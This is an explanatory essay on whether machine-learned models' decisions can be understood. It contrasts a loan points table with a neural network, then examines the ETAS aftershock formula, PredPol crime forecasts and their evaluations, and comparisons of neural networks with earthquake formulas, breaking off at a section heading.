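# Why some decisions of machine-learned models may be beyond human understanding

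## What it means to understand a model's decision

In machine learning, a procedure fits a program's behaviour to recorded examples, so no programmer has to write the rules. The resulting program, called a model, takes an input, such as a borrower's details, a photograph or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a probability, a label or the next word. Many of the most capable models are neural networks, and even the people who build them often cannot explain a network's decisions. Some researchers expect that better methods will eventually make these decisions clear, while others argue that some decisions rest on patterns and steps that no person could ever follow. They disagree partly because the word "understand" has several meanings, which a loan application can illustrate.

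### A loan and a points table

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) gives a five-line points table for estimating the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. A computer search fitted the table to a public dataset of 150,000 people. The right-hand column applies each line to an invented applicant, aged 40.

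| Fact about the borrower | Points | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 | no: 0 |
| Share of revolving credit (mostly cards) in use | 1 per 10%, at most 15 | 60%: 6 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 1 | nine: 1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 | none: 0 |
| Any earlier payment 30 or more days late | 9 | yes: 9 |
| Total | | 16 |

A second table gives the risk for each range of totals: 2.8% for 9 points or fewer, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0% at the maximum of 25. A lender who accepts risks of up to 10% flags everyone with 10 points or more. If the lender refuses everyone it flags, our applicant, who has 16 points, gets no loan.

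The applicant can now use the table to get exact answers about the decision. The late payment counted most, with 9 of the 16 points. Paying off the cards would not be enough, because the total would fall only to 10. If the applicant then closed two of the nine credit lines, the total would fall to 9 and the lender would approve the application. The dataset records monthly income, but the table has no line for it, so income did not affect the decision.

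Tables of this kind are in daily use. According to *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2013), doctors like them because the user only has to add, subtract and multiply a few meaningful numbers.

### The same loan and a neural network

Now let the lender replace the table with a small neural network, trained on the same records and using all ten facts that the dataset holds about each borrower. The network consists of simple units, its neurons. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

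h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b)

A common choice of σ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the first layer has fifty neurons, a second layer of fifty takes the first layer's results as its inputs, and a final neuron turns the second layer's results into a probability. The network then has 3,050 weights and 101 biases. Training fits these 3,151 numbers, called parameters, to the data, and large language models have billions of them.

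Engineers choose the arrangement of neurons. As Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe it, this choice fixes only a family of possible functions, one for each setting of the weights, and training picks a member of the family. The weights start at arbitrary values. The training program runs the network on borrowers whose outcome is on record and measures the error with a loss function, for instance (y − f(x))², where f(x) is the network's output and y is 1 for a borrower who fell behind and 0 for one who did not. It then works out, for each parameter w, how the loss L would respond to a tiny change, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it:

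w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the engineers test the network on borrowers whose data was not used in training. The trained parameters define the learned function, the rule that leads from inputs to outputs. Nobody chose what any one neuron would respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

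Suppose the network gives our applicant a risk of 27%, close to the table's figure. Some of the applicant's questions are still easy to answer. Anyone with access to the network can set card use to zero, run it again and read off the new risk. But no single line in the network shows what counted most. Card use feeds into all fifty neurons of the first layer. Each neuron combines it with the nine other facts, and whether the neuron passes anything on depends on the combination. Income almost certainly entered the calculation, but the direction and size of its effect may differ from one applicant to the next.

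Knowing every parameter is not enough to understand the network's decision. A person with the full list could do the 3,050 multiplications by hand in about eight and a half hours, at ten seconds each, and arrive at 27% without learning anything about the reasons for it. Unlike the 9 in the points table, which stands for a late payment, the network's 1,204th weight has no meaning that anyone has written down. Its position in the list is also arbitrary, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Fifty neurons can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways.

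Physicists face a similar problem. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that one could in principle describe any physical system through its subatomic particles, but no person could take in the description and no computer could work it through. Scientists instead use coarser descriptions that are accurate enough for their purpose. Understanding the network likewise requires a coarser description that is still true of it. Such a description may not exist, or may be too long to be useful.

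### Four things that pass for understanding

*Predicting the output* is the easiest to achieve. A loan officer who has seen a thousand refusals may guess the next one correctly, and a second copy of the network will predict the first's outputs without error, but neither prediction shows how the model reached its decision.

*Following the steps* requires more, and it can be read loosely or strictly. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) defines "simulatability" as a person's ability to go through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time, and "decomposability" as each input, parameter and calculation having an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these terms. The clerk with the list of weights can go through the calculations slowly, but has no intuitive explanation for any part of them. Size matters as much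 as type. Lipton argues that linear formulas and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because one with enough terms or branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

*Knowing why those steps were learned* is a question about the model's history. For the points table the answer is nearly complete. The search looked for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that would give the highest net benefit, a score that credits the lender for each bad borrower caught and charges it for each good one flagged by mistake:

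net benefit at threshold p = TP/N − (FP/N) · p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of borrowers the table correctly flags, FP is the number it wrongly flags, and N is the total number of borrowers. At a threshold of 10%, each wrongly flagged borrower offsets one ninth of a correctly flagged one. Chi and Birbil added up this score over ten thresholds. A late payment carries 9 points because that number, together with the other four, gave a high total.

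No comparable answer exists for the network, although it was also trained toward an explicit goal. Stein and Raidl distinguish "prediction opacity", not knowing what patterns the finished function encodes, from "learning opacity", not understanding how the weights reached their final values. Learning opacity remains even for designers who can inspect the entire training run. Small differences in the starting weights or the data can change the course of training, and each update depends on earlier ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that research on the mechanisms inside trained networks has generally prioritized describing them over explaining how and why they form.

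*Knowing why the output is correct* depends on facts about the world. Lipton retells a case in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A doctor could easily have followed the model's inference from asthma to lower risk, but would have endangered patients by using it to decide who needed care least. Conversely, anyone can confirm by multiplication that two numbers are the factors of a third, even if the method that found them is obscure.

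Our applicant is in a worse position than either. The table's 26.8% means that about 27 in 100 borrowers with such totals fall behind. We can't tell from this whether our applicant would have, and nobody will find out because the lender refused the loan.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The points table is an example. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a much-cited polemic, describes such models as "constrained in model form" and says that the right constraint varies with the field, so no single definition fits every field. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards, for a model that is not itself interpretable. Often the method fits a second, simpler model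 to the outputs of the first.

Such an account can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the records she has worked with. A second model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that the person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the first model has no such rule. An explanation is faithful when it describes the computation that produced the output, so the rule about race is unfaithful.

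Rudin goes further, arguing that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make it redundant. This seems too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without misdescribing what it keeps, as a correct summary of a long proof does. Her argument does hold against simple models presented as substitutes for complex ones in all cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues reach a milder version of the same conclusion, that most current methods give explanations that are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading".

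Rudin recommends using interpretable models from the start. She calls it a myth that this must reduce accuracy, at least for structured data whose columns already mean something. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. Loan records are also structured data, so the lender in our example may have gained little from the network. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, brings major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define, though she thinks some of it can be built in without losing accuracy. A photograph is a grid of pixels, with no columns that already mean something. If some decisions are beyond human understanding, they are therefore more likely to involve data like images than loan records.

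### Three sources of opacity

A model is opaque to a person who cannot explain its decisions, so a model that is opaque to an applicant may be clear to an engineer. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) traced opacity to secrecy, lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how machines compute and how people reason.

Secrecy can hide even a simple rule. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. Publishing the formula would remove this kind of opacity. Other people could see the model but lack the training to read code or statistics. Teaching them would help, as would an adviser with those skills. None of these remedies resolves the mismatch. If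 a lender published all 3,151 parameters and hired a specialist to read them to the applicant, neither the specialist nor the applicant would have a reason for the refusal.

The three often occur together, and people who complain of a "black box" do not always say which they mean. Rudin, for example, uses the term both for functions that are proprietary and for those "too complicated for any human to comprehend". Only the mismatch raises the question of whether understanding is possible at all.

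### "Not yet" and "never"

People make two claims about this mismatch, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that nobody yet understands how certain models reach their decisions. Barez and colleagues make it when they define an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that as models grow, "reasoning emerges that we cannot yet trace". The stronger claim is that people cannot understand these decisions, now or later. Mittelstadt and colleagues come close to it when they write that the functions in use "may well be too complex for humans to comprehend". Rudin makes the claim more firmly, saying that deep learning models tend to be too complex to comprehend because they are highly recursive.

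There is plenty of evidence for the weak claim, and writers easily move from it to the strong one. A failed attempt to explain a model shows that the methods of the time were inadequate, but the strong claim needs a reason why every later method would fail too. Stein and Raidl offer such a reason. They argue that sensitivity to starting weights, feedback and sensitivity to data are so basic to how networks learn that removing them would change the learning itself, and that some sources of opacity "may hence be irreducible". But their argument is about how a network acquires its weights. People might still be able to study the function a trained network computes even if they can never reconstruct its training history, just as they can follow a proof without knowing how its author found it.

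Optimism about understanding models also needs evidence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes the search for mechanisms inside networks as guided by a belief that a human-understandable description exists. Success on one small network supports that belief for that network, but leaves open how far it applies to a model with billions of parameters.

The meaning of the strong claim also depends on who "people" are. The claim is true of almost every network in commercial use, but not very interesting, if it is about one person with pencil and paper and a free afternoon, while it is a bold claim if it is about teams of specialists with computers and years to work.

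## Earthquake and crime models whose every term has a meaning

Some useful forecasting models are simple enough for one person to work through with pencil and paper. Seismologists forecast aftershocks with the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. In its formula, each earthquake raises the expected rate of later ones nearby. Apart from a map of background rates, the model has fewer than ten parameters, and a seismologist can explain what each one means. Mathematicians and criminologists in California adapted it to burglary and car theft, and the company PredPol sold the resulting forecasts to police departments. The crime model was just as easy to follow, but critics complained of secrecy, bias and inaccuracy.

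### The earthquake formula and its parts

ETAS joins several regularities that seismologists had already found in earthquake records. The Gutenberg–Richter law covers magnitude. In the form that Zhuang, Werner and colleagues (2011) give in *Basic models of seismicity*, the probability density of magnitude m, for earthquakes at or above a cut-off m₀, is

s(m) = β · exp(−β(m − m₀)), where β = b · ln 10

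The parameter b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. With b = 1, earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more are ten times rarer than those of magnitude 4 or more. *Self-similar aftershock rates* (2016) uses b = 1.09 to imitate Southern California, which makes earthquakes about twelve times rarer with each unit of magnitude.

The Omori–Utsu law covers timing. Aftershocks crowd into the first hours and then tail off. The probability density for one of them arriving t days after the earthquake that triggered it is

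g(t) = ((p − 1)/c) · (1 + t/c)^(−p)

Here p sets how steeply the rate declines and c sets how soon the decline begins. Zhuang and colleagues fitted the model to earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above in central and western Japan between 1926 and 1995, and got p = 1.15 and c = 0.04 days, or about an hour. With those values, the rate ten days after an earthquake is about a fourteenth of the rate after one day. If the curve held indefinitely, half of the direct aftershocks would arrive within four days of the earthquake, and a tenth would arrive more than 500 years after it.

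A productivity law covers numbers. On average, an earthquake of magnitude m directly triggers

κ(m) = A · exp(α(m − m₀))

aftershocks. A is the number for an earthquake right at the cut-off, and α sets how fast the number grows with magnitude. In the Japanese data α was 1.135, so an earthquake of magnitude 7 triggers about thirty times as many aftershocks as one of magnitude 4. Anyone can work out further consequences from the formulas. If b is about 1, each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer but only about three times as productive, so the small ones together trigger more aftershocks than the large ones do.

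The Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata proposed ETAS in 1988 as a model of timing alone. In *Space-Time Point-Process Models for Earthquake Occurrences*, Ogata extended it to location, trying out several versions and comparing how well they fitted the records. The general form for the rate of earthquakes at time t and place (x, y) is

λ(t, x, y) = μ(x, y) + Σ κ(mₖ) · g(t − tₖ) · f(x − xₖ, y − yₖ; mₖ)

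The background rate μ is the rate of earthquakes that no earlier earthquake triggered. It varies from place to place but not over time. The sum has one term for every earlier earthquake k on record. In each term, κ is the expected number of direct aftershocks, g spreads them over time, and f spreads them over the map around the earthquake's location. Aftershocks enter the sum like any other earthquake, so they can trigger aftershocks of their own. *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) explains the name by comparison with an epidemic. A background earthquake is like an infected person who arrives from outside and starts a chain of infections that eventually dies out.

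If the forecast for a town triples overnight, a seismologist can see from the terms of the sum which earthquakes raised it. The formula also gives the probability that a given earthquake was a background event: μ/λ, the background rate divided by the total rate at that time and place.

### From aftershocks to burglaries

Criminologists had noticed a similar pattern in crime. Since the 1990s, as the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid recounts in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, researchers in the United States and Britain have found that most crimes fall repeatedly on a small number of victims and spread to nearby places. After a burglary, the house and its neighbours are at higher risk of burglary for a time, which criminologists call near-repeat victimisation. This may happen because the burglar now knows the house and the street, or because the house was always an easy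 target and the first burglary only revealed that.

The pattern looks enough like a run of aftershocks for the same mathematics to apply. Reinhart (2018), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, names earthquakes, infectious disease and crime as fields that use this class of model. For crime, Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), divided police districts into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and wrote the rate of crime in box n as

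λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over the past crimes in the box, and t − tᵢ is the number of days since each one. The background rate μₙ is the box's standing risk. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Each part has a counterpart in the earthquake formula:

| | Earthquakes | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
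| Standing risk | μ(x, y), varying over the map | μₙ, estimated from the past year's crimes |
| Events triggered by each event | κ(m), more for larger magnitudes | θ, the same for every crime |
| Fading over time | slows down, leaving a long tail | a constant fraction per day |
| Spread over the map | f, thinning with distance | none outside the box |

A burglary next door therefore counts only if it falls in the same box. At four every morning the software refitted the parameters to the previous 365 days of crime reports and ranked the boxes by λ. The top twenty went onto a map for the officers.

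### A rate worked out by hand

Take a box with μ = 0.05 burglaries a day, which is about 18 a year and makes it a badly hit block. Let θ be 0.3 and ω be 0.1, and suppose that burglars struck there 2 days ago and 10 days ago. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the real one:

λ = 0.05 + 0.03 · e^(−0.2) + 0.03 · e^(−1) ≈ 0.050 + 0.025 + 0.011 = 0.086

About 58% of the rate is background, 29% comes from the recent burglary and 13% from the older one. This breakdown is all a police captain needs to understand why this box made the list. The formula explains the rate faithfully because it is the computation itself. The captain can also use it to see what would change the rate. Without the burglary two days ago, the rate would be 0.061. If the coming week is quiet, the extra risk from both burglaries will halve and the rate will fall to 0.068. The formula doesn't include anyone's age,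 race or income, although any of these may have affected which crimes reached the police records.

The fitting is nearly as easy to follow as the formula. Mohler and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from a guess at the parameters and repeats two steps until the values settle. First, it divides every recorded crime among its possible sources, in the same proportions as above. A burglary in our box today would count as 0.58 of a background crime, 0.29 of an offspring of the recent burglary and 0.13 of an offspring of the older one. Second, it uses these fractions to reset the parameters. It sets θ to the share of all crimes that count as offspring, 1/ω to the average delay between a crime and its offspring, and μ to the number of background crimes per day. Each fitted value is thus an average of something a person can name, unlike the 1,204th weight in the lender's network. We also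 know where the arbitrary choices came from. The boxes are 150 metres wide because that was the size of a city block in one of the Los Angeles districts, and Mohler and colleagues admit that they chose the 365 days subjectively.

A model of this kind can learn more than a few numbers and stay readable. The French seismologist David Marsan, whose algorithm inspired the California group, lets the data determine the shape of the decay curve instead of assuming it. He told Benbouzid that this is "a little like a neural network". The resulting curves were very close to the laws that seismologists usually write in by hand. A curve fitted this way still describes the extra risk at each time after an event, whatever its shape, so anyone can plot and examine it.

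### A parole tally from 1928

Readable models of human conduct are much older than PredPol. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for predicting which prisoners would break parole. He grouped past parolees by facts such as type of offence, work record and previous convictions, and looked for groups that had broken parole less often than average. A prisoner got one point for each such group he belonged to, and a higher total meant a lower predicted risk of breaking parole.

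Burgess's tally is even simpler than the points table for loans, because every fact has the same weight, and a parole board could explain a low total in the same way. That explanation would not establish whether a pattern among earlier parolees still held for later ones.

### Understanding the formula without understanding earthquakes

ETAS has no terms for rock, faults or stress. Zhuang and colleagues state that its formulation is based on empirical statistics. They list five functions that researchers have used for f, which spreads aftershocks over the map, and single out the one that usually fits best, which nobody had to derive from mechanics. They also cite studies in which ETAS described short-term seismicity better than versions of a physics-based model did, so a formula that reflects more of the physics does not necessarily forecast better.

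Marsan cares about the decay curve because it may hold clues to how one earthquake triggers another. He told Benbouzid that short-term predictions rarely succeed. Seismologists predicted that an earthquake would strike Parkfield, a heavily instrumented village on California's San Andreas Fault, in 1988, but it came in 2004.

Even the model's basic categories are uncertain. *Nowcasting ETAS Earthquakes* (2023) points out that it is not clear when a cascade of aftershocks ends and later earthquakes count as background. The line is especially hard to draw when the tail lasts 500 years. In a review of methods for separating the two kinds of event, Marsan and his co-authors warned that their exact nature "may not exist at all". The ratio μ/λ is well defined, but it may not correspond to any physical difference between earthquakes.

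The crime model has the same weakness. In our box, the recent burglary accounts for exactly 29% of the calculated rate, but it may not have caused 29% of the danger, because repeated burglaries of an easy target could be counted as contagion when the model is fitted. In an email to Marsan, Mohler called the separation of contagion from outside fluctuations "a somewhat open problem".

The forecasts also leave out why crime gathers where it does. Aaron Sankin, a reporter at the technology news site The Markup, contrasts them with risk terrain modelling, a method from Rutgers University that compares crime reports with land use. For example, says Joel Caplan, one of its developers, carjackings might all occur at petrol stations near motorway ramps and bus stops, which suggests that the thieves want a quick escape. In Newark, New Jersey, the method linked assaults to abandoned properties, among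 other places, and local groups turned some of the vacant lots into public spaces. Such links help us understand crime better than a high μ does, though Caplan could not point to figures on whether the changes to the properties reduced crime.

### Published mathematics, secret code

PredPol's product was opaque to outsiders because the company kept its source code a trade secret, not because the model was complex. Its founders had published the equations in a statistics journal. *Predictive Policing*, a 2024 survey of the mathematics by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, notes that the company's patent rests on the same ETAS model. Researchers could therefore rebuild the method and test it without the company's help.

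They could not check that the product still worked as published. In 2019 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, asked PredPol whether its software was still based on this type of model, and the company did not reply. PredPol had told police departments in a presentation that its mathematics was complicated for "normal mortal humans". Kristian Lum, a researcher who had rebuilt the algorithm and run it on real crime data, told Motherboard that in practice it was mostly a moving average of past records. If she is right, describing the method in terms of earthquakes and aftershocks made a simple rule seem more complicated than it was.

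### The field trial and the seismologist's reanalysis

Mohler and colleagues tested the formula in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013, for a combined 510 test days. Each day a crime analyst and the software separately chose sets of twenty boxes, and a random draw decided which choices the officers received. The two kinds of map looked identical, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

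To keep patrols from affecting the results, the researchers measured each method's accuracy on days when officers were not given its boxes. In the Southwest division, the formula's boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries and car crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's boxes and 1.0% for boxes placed at random. In two districts of Kent, England, where no officers received the forecasts, the formula's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in one district and 6.8% in the other, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's.

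The trial's best-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime, comes from a regression of each day's crimes on the minutes that officers spent in the boxes. For the formula's boxes, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division, from an estimated 58 with no patrols in the boxes. The 7.4% therefore does not measure the formula's advantage over the analysts. Patrols of the analysts' boxes had an estimated effect about half as large, which could be due to chance. Mohler and colleagues do not report a test of the difference between the two effects, and their standard errors are so large that chance could easily account for it. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

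The random draw determined which map the officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went there when they had spare time, and they probably had less of it on days with many crimes. That alone could explain why crime was lower when patrol time was higher, even if the patrols deterred no crime. Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, and two of them had founded it.

The trial also did not show that the aftershock term contributed much. The formula predicted about twice as many crimes as maps of the last three or seven days, but the paper gives no figures for a map of the whole past year, which would be close to using μ alone. The formula's boxes also changed little from day to day. In Southwest, 97% of them were on the list again the next day and 62% were there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's boxes. This fits Lum's description of a moving average.

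Marsan's reanalysis supports the same conclusion. At Benbouzid's request, he ran his own method on burglaries in Chicago's public crime data, which the California group had used in an earlier publication. In his best model, contagion accounted for only 1.7% of events. With θ = 0.017 in our worked example, the rate would be 0.052, and 96% of it would be background. Marsan saw good reason to doubt that such models could outperform simple maps of crime hotspots. He also found that burglaries followed a different pattern in 2015 than in 2014, which is a problem for any model that uses the past year to predict the next day.

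Mohler replied that the triggered share varied widely by city and type of crime, from 0 to 0.5. He suspected that Marsan's version, with over thirty parameters, was fitting noise, but granted that a simpler model might perform better. Marsan, without accusing the Californians of dishonesty, objected that they made the background rate more flexible when the pattern changed, whereas he would have asked the Chicago police what had happened. Both men understood every term in the formula but disagreed about whether it was useful.

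### Records that depend on where the police go

Seismographs record an earthquake wherever it strikes, while police records depend on who calls the police and where officers already are. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, told Motherboard that this is the main difference between earthquake data and crime data. If forecasts send officers to a district, any crimes they find there go into the data for the next forecast, so the system "is predicting future policing, not future crime", according to a study he co-wrote.

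In the study, Ensign and colleagues show the loop with a toy model, which Johnson and colleagues describe in their survey. An urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the police draw a ball and send an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the police put the ball back with another of the same colour. Otherwise they just put it back. When both districts have the same amount of crime, the share of patrols need not settle at one half, and it depends on the starting mix of balls. When A has even slightly more crime, it eventually gets all the patrols.

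The result depends on the strong assumption that a crime enters the records only if an officer on patrol finds it. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts themselves, so the loop should be much weaker for the crimes in the Los Angeles trial than for drug offences. The best-known simulation did use drug offences. In it, Lum and William Isaac applied the published formula to police records from Oakland, California. The forecasts targeted people of colour about twice as often as white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. But Motherboard reports that, according to PredPol's own documents, the software cannot predict drug crime.

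Victims' reports also introduce bias. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá in which districts that reported more of their crime received more than their fair share of predicted hotspots. Two of the three people who wrote the survey have signed a letter calling on mathematicians to boycott work with the police, but the urn result is a theorem that anyone can check. Ensign and colleagues were also able to work out a different rule for adding balls that makes the mix in the urn settle at the true ratio of crime rates.

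### What "under 1%" means

The harshest assessment of the software used data from Plainfield, New Jersey, a town of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with the town's crime reports. Each forecast named a box, a shift of about eleven hours and a type of crime. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under half a percent, matched a reported crime. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The reporters left out boxes that officers had visited, in case the visits had prevented crimes, but including them made no real difference. Plainfield's police said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols. When the article appeared, PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, was about to close, and the company that hired its engineers did not buy the crime-prediction code.

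The finding is damaging, but the percentage makes it look worse than it is. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the software issued 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in nearly ten months. Even if each crime had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. Overlapping forecasts could raise that maximum somewhat, since one crime could then match several.

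A fairer measure is the share of crimes that fell inside a forecast, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. That is slightly better than the 9.8% in Kent that Mohler and colleagues counted as a success, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the towns, the mix of crimes and the sizes of the boxes all differ. The Markup still judged the software only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and noted that local officers would know the trouble spots anyway. A police chief in Elgin, Illinois, said her officers had made the same complaint.

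The formula does not imply a high success rate for single boxes. The box in our worked example, with two recent burglaries, has a rate of 0.086 burglaries a day, so it has about a 92% chance of no burglary the next day.

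## Learned models tested against the older formulas

There would be good reason to give up a readable formula that forecasts poorly if a learned model did better with the same records. Researchers have compared the two on aftershocks and reoffending. In most cases the learned model did little or no better, although two earthquake models from the summer of 2026 are partial exceptions.

### A large network and a measure of distance

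Seismologists have long had good formulas for the timing and size of aftershocks, but predicting where they will occur is harder. One common physical criterion, the change in Coulomb failure stress, estimates how much closer a large earthquake has brought nearby faults to slipping. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (August 2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues tried to improve on this criterion with a neural network.

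The researchers divided the rock around 118 large earthquakes into cubes five kilometres wide, out to 100 kilometres from the rupture and 50 kilometres down. For each cube, they calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress. The network's inputs were the absolute values of the six components of that change and the negatives of those values. The network had six layers of fifty neurons and 13,451 parameters, and it produced a score for whether the cube would contain an aftershock within a year. The researchers trained it on about three quarters of the earthquakes and tested it on the rest.

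The main measure of success was the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks a higher score than a randomly chosen cube without them. Guessing yields 0.5. The Coulomb criterion reached 0.583 and the network 0.849.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched the network with a logistic regression, which amounts to a single neuron whose output lies between 0 and 1:

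score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀ x)))

Here x is the sum of the absolute stress changes in the cube. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which for any positive β₁ is the same as the order of x. The two fitted parameters therefore do not affect the AUC, and the result of 0.85 required no learning. In the network paper, two other stress measures, each used alone, also reached about 0.847. Mignan and Broccardo note that largely the same team had already published results this good for single stress measures in 2017.

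They then replaced stress with two quantities that are easier to measure: the distance r from the cube to the rupture and the average slip d along the fault, both in metres.

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10.18 − 2.32 · log₁₀ r + 1.16 · log₁₀ d)))

With one metre of slip, the score is 0.71 at 10 kilometres, 0.5 at 24 kilometres and 0.19 at 100 kilometres. Because 1.16 is half of 2.32, four times as much slip doubles the distance at which each score occurs. Within any one earthquake d is the same for every cube, so the formula ranks the cubes by how close they are to the rupture.

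| Forecast | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | none | 0.583 |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Sum of absolute stress changes | 2 | 0.85 |
| Distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

For the network and both regressions, only about one in twenty of the cubes that scored above 0.5 contained an aftershock. A score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance of an aftershock, because the training data held equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks, whereas in reality most cubes have none.

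The neural network beat the Coulomb criterion at forecasting aftershock locations, but almost any sensible measure of how strongly the earthquake had disturbed the rock would have done so too. The network was also easier to understand than its size suggests, because on an idealised fault each of three simple stress measures accounted for more than 98% of the variation in its forecast. *Deep learning for aftershock location patterns and the earthquake cycle* (DeVries, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) cited the work against the "common assertion" that deep learning produces black boxes. The objection is reasonable, because 13,451 parameters can encode a function that a person could write on one line. The researchers found the simple measures by comparing the network's forecast with forty known quantities. The same search would find no match for a network whose function resembled no known quantity.

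A network can still look better than it is when it is compared with a weak formula. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) examines a network that forecasts the weekly number of earthquakes in each cell of a map. The network beat a linear formula at first, but its advantage disappeared when the formula was given a separate constant for each cell to account for some places having more earthquakes than others.

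### Neural point processes and ETAS

ETAS, the aftershock formula from the previous section, is a much stronger baseline than the Coulomb criterion. The learned models most similar to ETAS are neural point processes. They also model sequences of earthquakes in continuous time, but a neural network replaces some or all of the hand-written curves for how triggering fades with time and distance.

Early tests of these models made them look promising. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports serious faults in the most widely used test dataset, a set of Japanese earthquakes. The dataset left out the months around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as an outlier, although forecasters care most about sequences like that one. It also alternated training and test periods, so a model could train on aftershocks and then be tested on the days just before them. Nobody had compared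 the networks with ETAS either.

Stockman and colleagues built a new benchmark from Californian earthquake records for 1971 to 2021, always testing models on later years than those used for training. None of the five neural point processes they tried outperformed ETAS. They scored three of the five by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives high rates when and where earthquakes happened and low rates elsewhere. The networks' timing scores were close to those of ETAS and occasionally slightly higher, but ETAS scored better on location in every dataset.

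The other two networks, SMASH and DSTPP, can only produce simulated earthquakes. Each model, including ETAS, simulated every test day 10,000 times and failed a day if the real number of earthquakes was too extreme to fit its simulations. A correct model would pass on about 95% of days. Depending on the dataset, ETAS passed on 88% to 96% of days, SMASH on 69% to 86%, and DSTPP on 0.5% to 88%.

The networks lost to ETAS because they lacked information that the formula used. None of the five used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, which in ETAS determine how many aftershocks to expect. At least two used only the last 20 earthquakes, whereas ETAS sums over the whole record. The networks did relatively well in quiet periods, when magnitudes matter less, because they could follow slow changes in the background rate that this version of ETAS treated as constant. The benchmark shows that these designs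 were poor substitutes for the formula, but the difference in information makes it weaker evidence about networks in general.

Networks with more suitable inputs had already done better on narrower tests. *EarthquakeNPP* mentions two that include magnitudes and did moderately better than a version of ETAS that ignores location. *Using Deep Learning for Flexible and Scalable Earthquake Forecasting* (2023) reports that one of them did better only when it was trained on more than about 10,000 earthquakes. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues included location in *Forecasting future earthquakes with deep neural networks* (2025), giving maps of the energy released by past Californian earthquakes to a different kind of network. Its long-term forecasts came close to those of an elaborate version of ETAS.

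### Two networks that came out ahead

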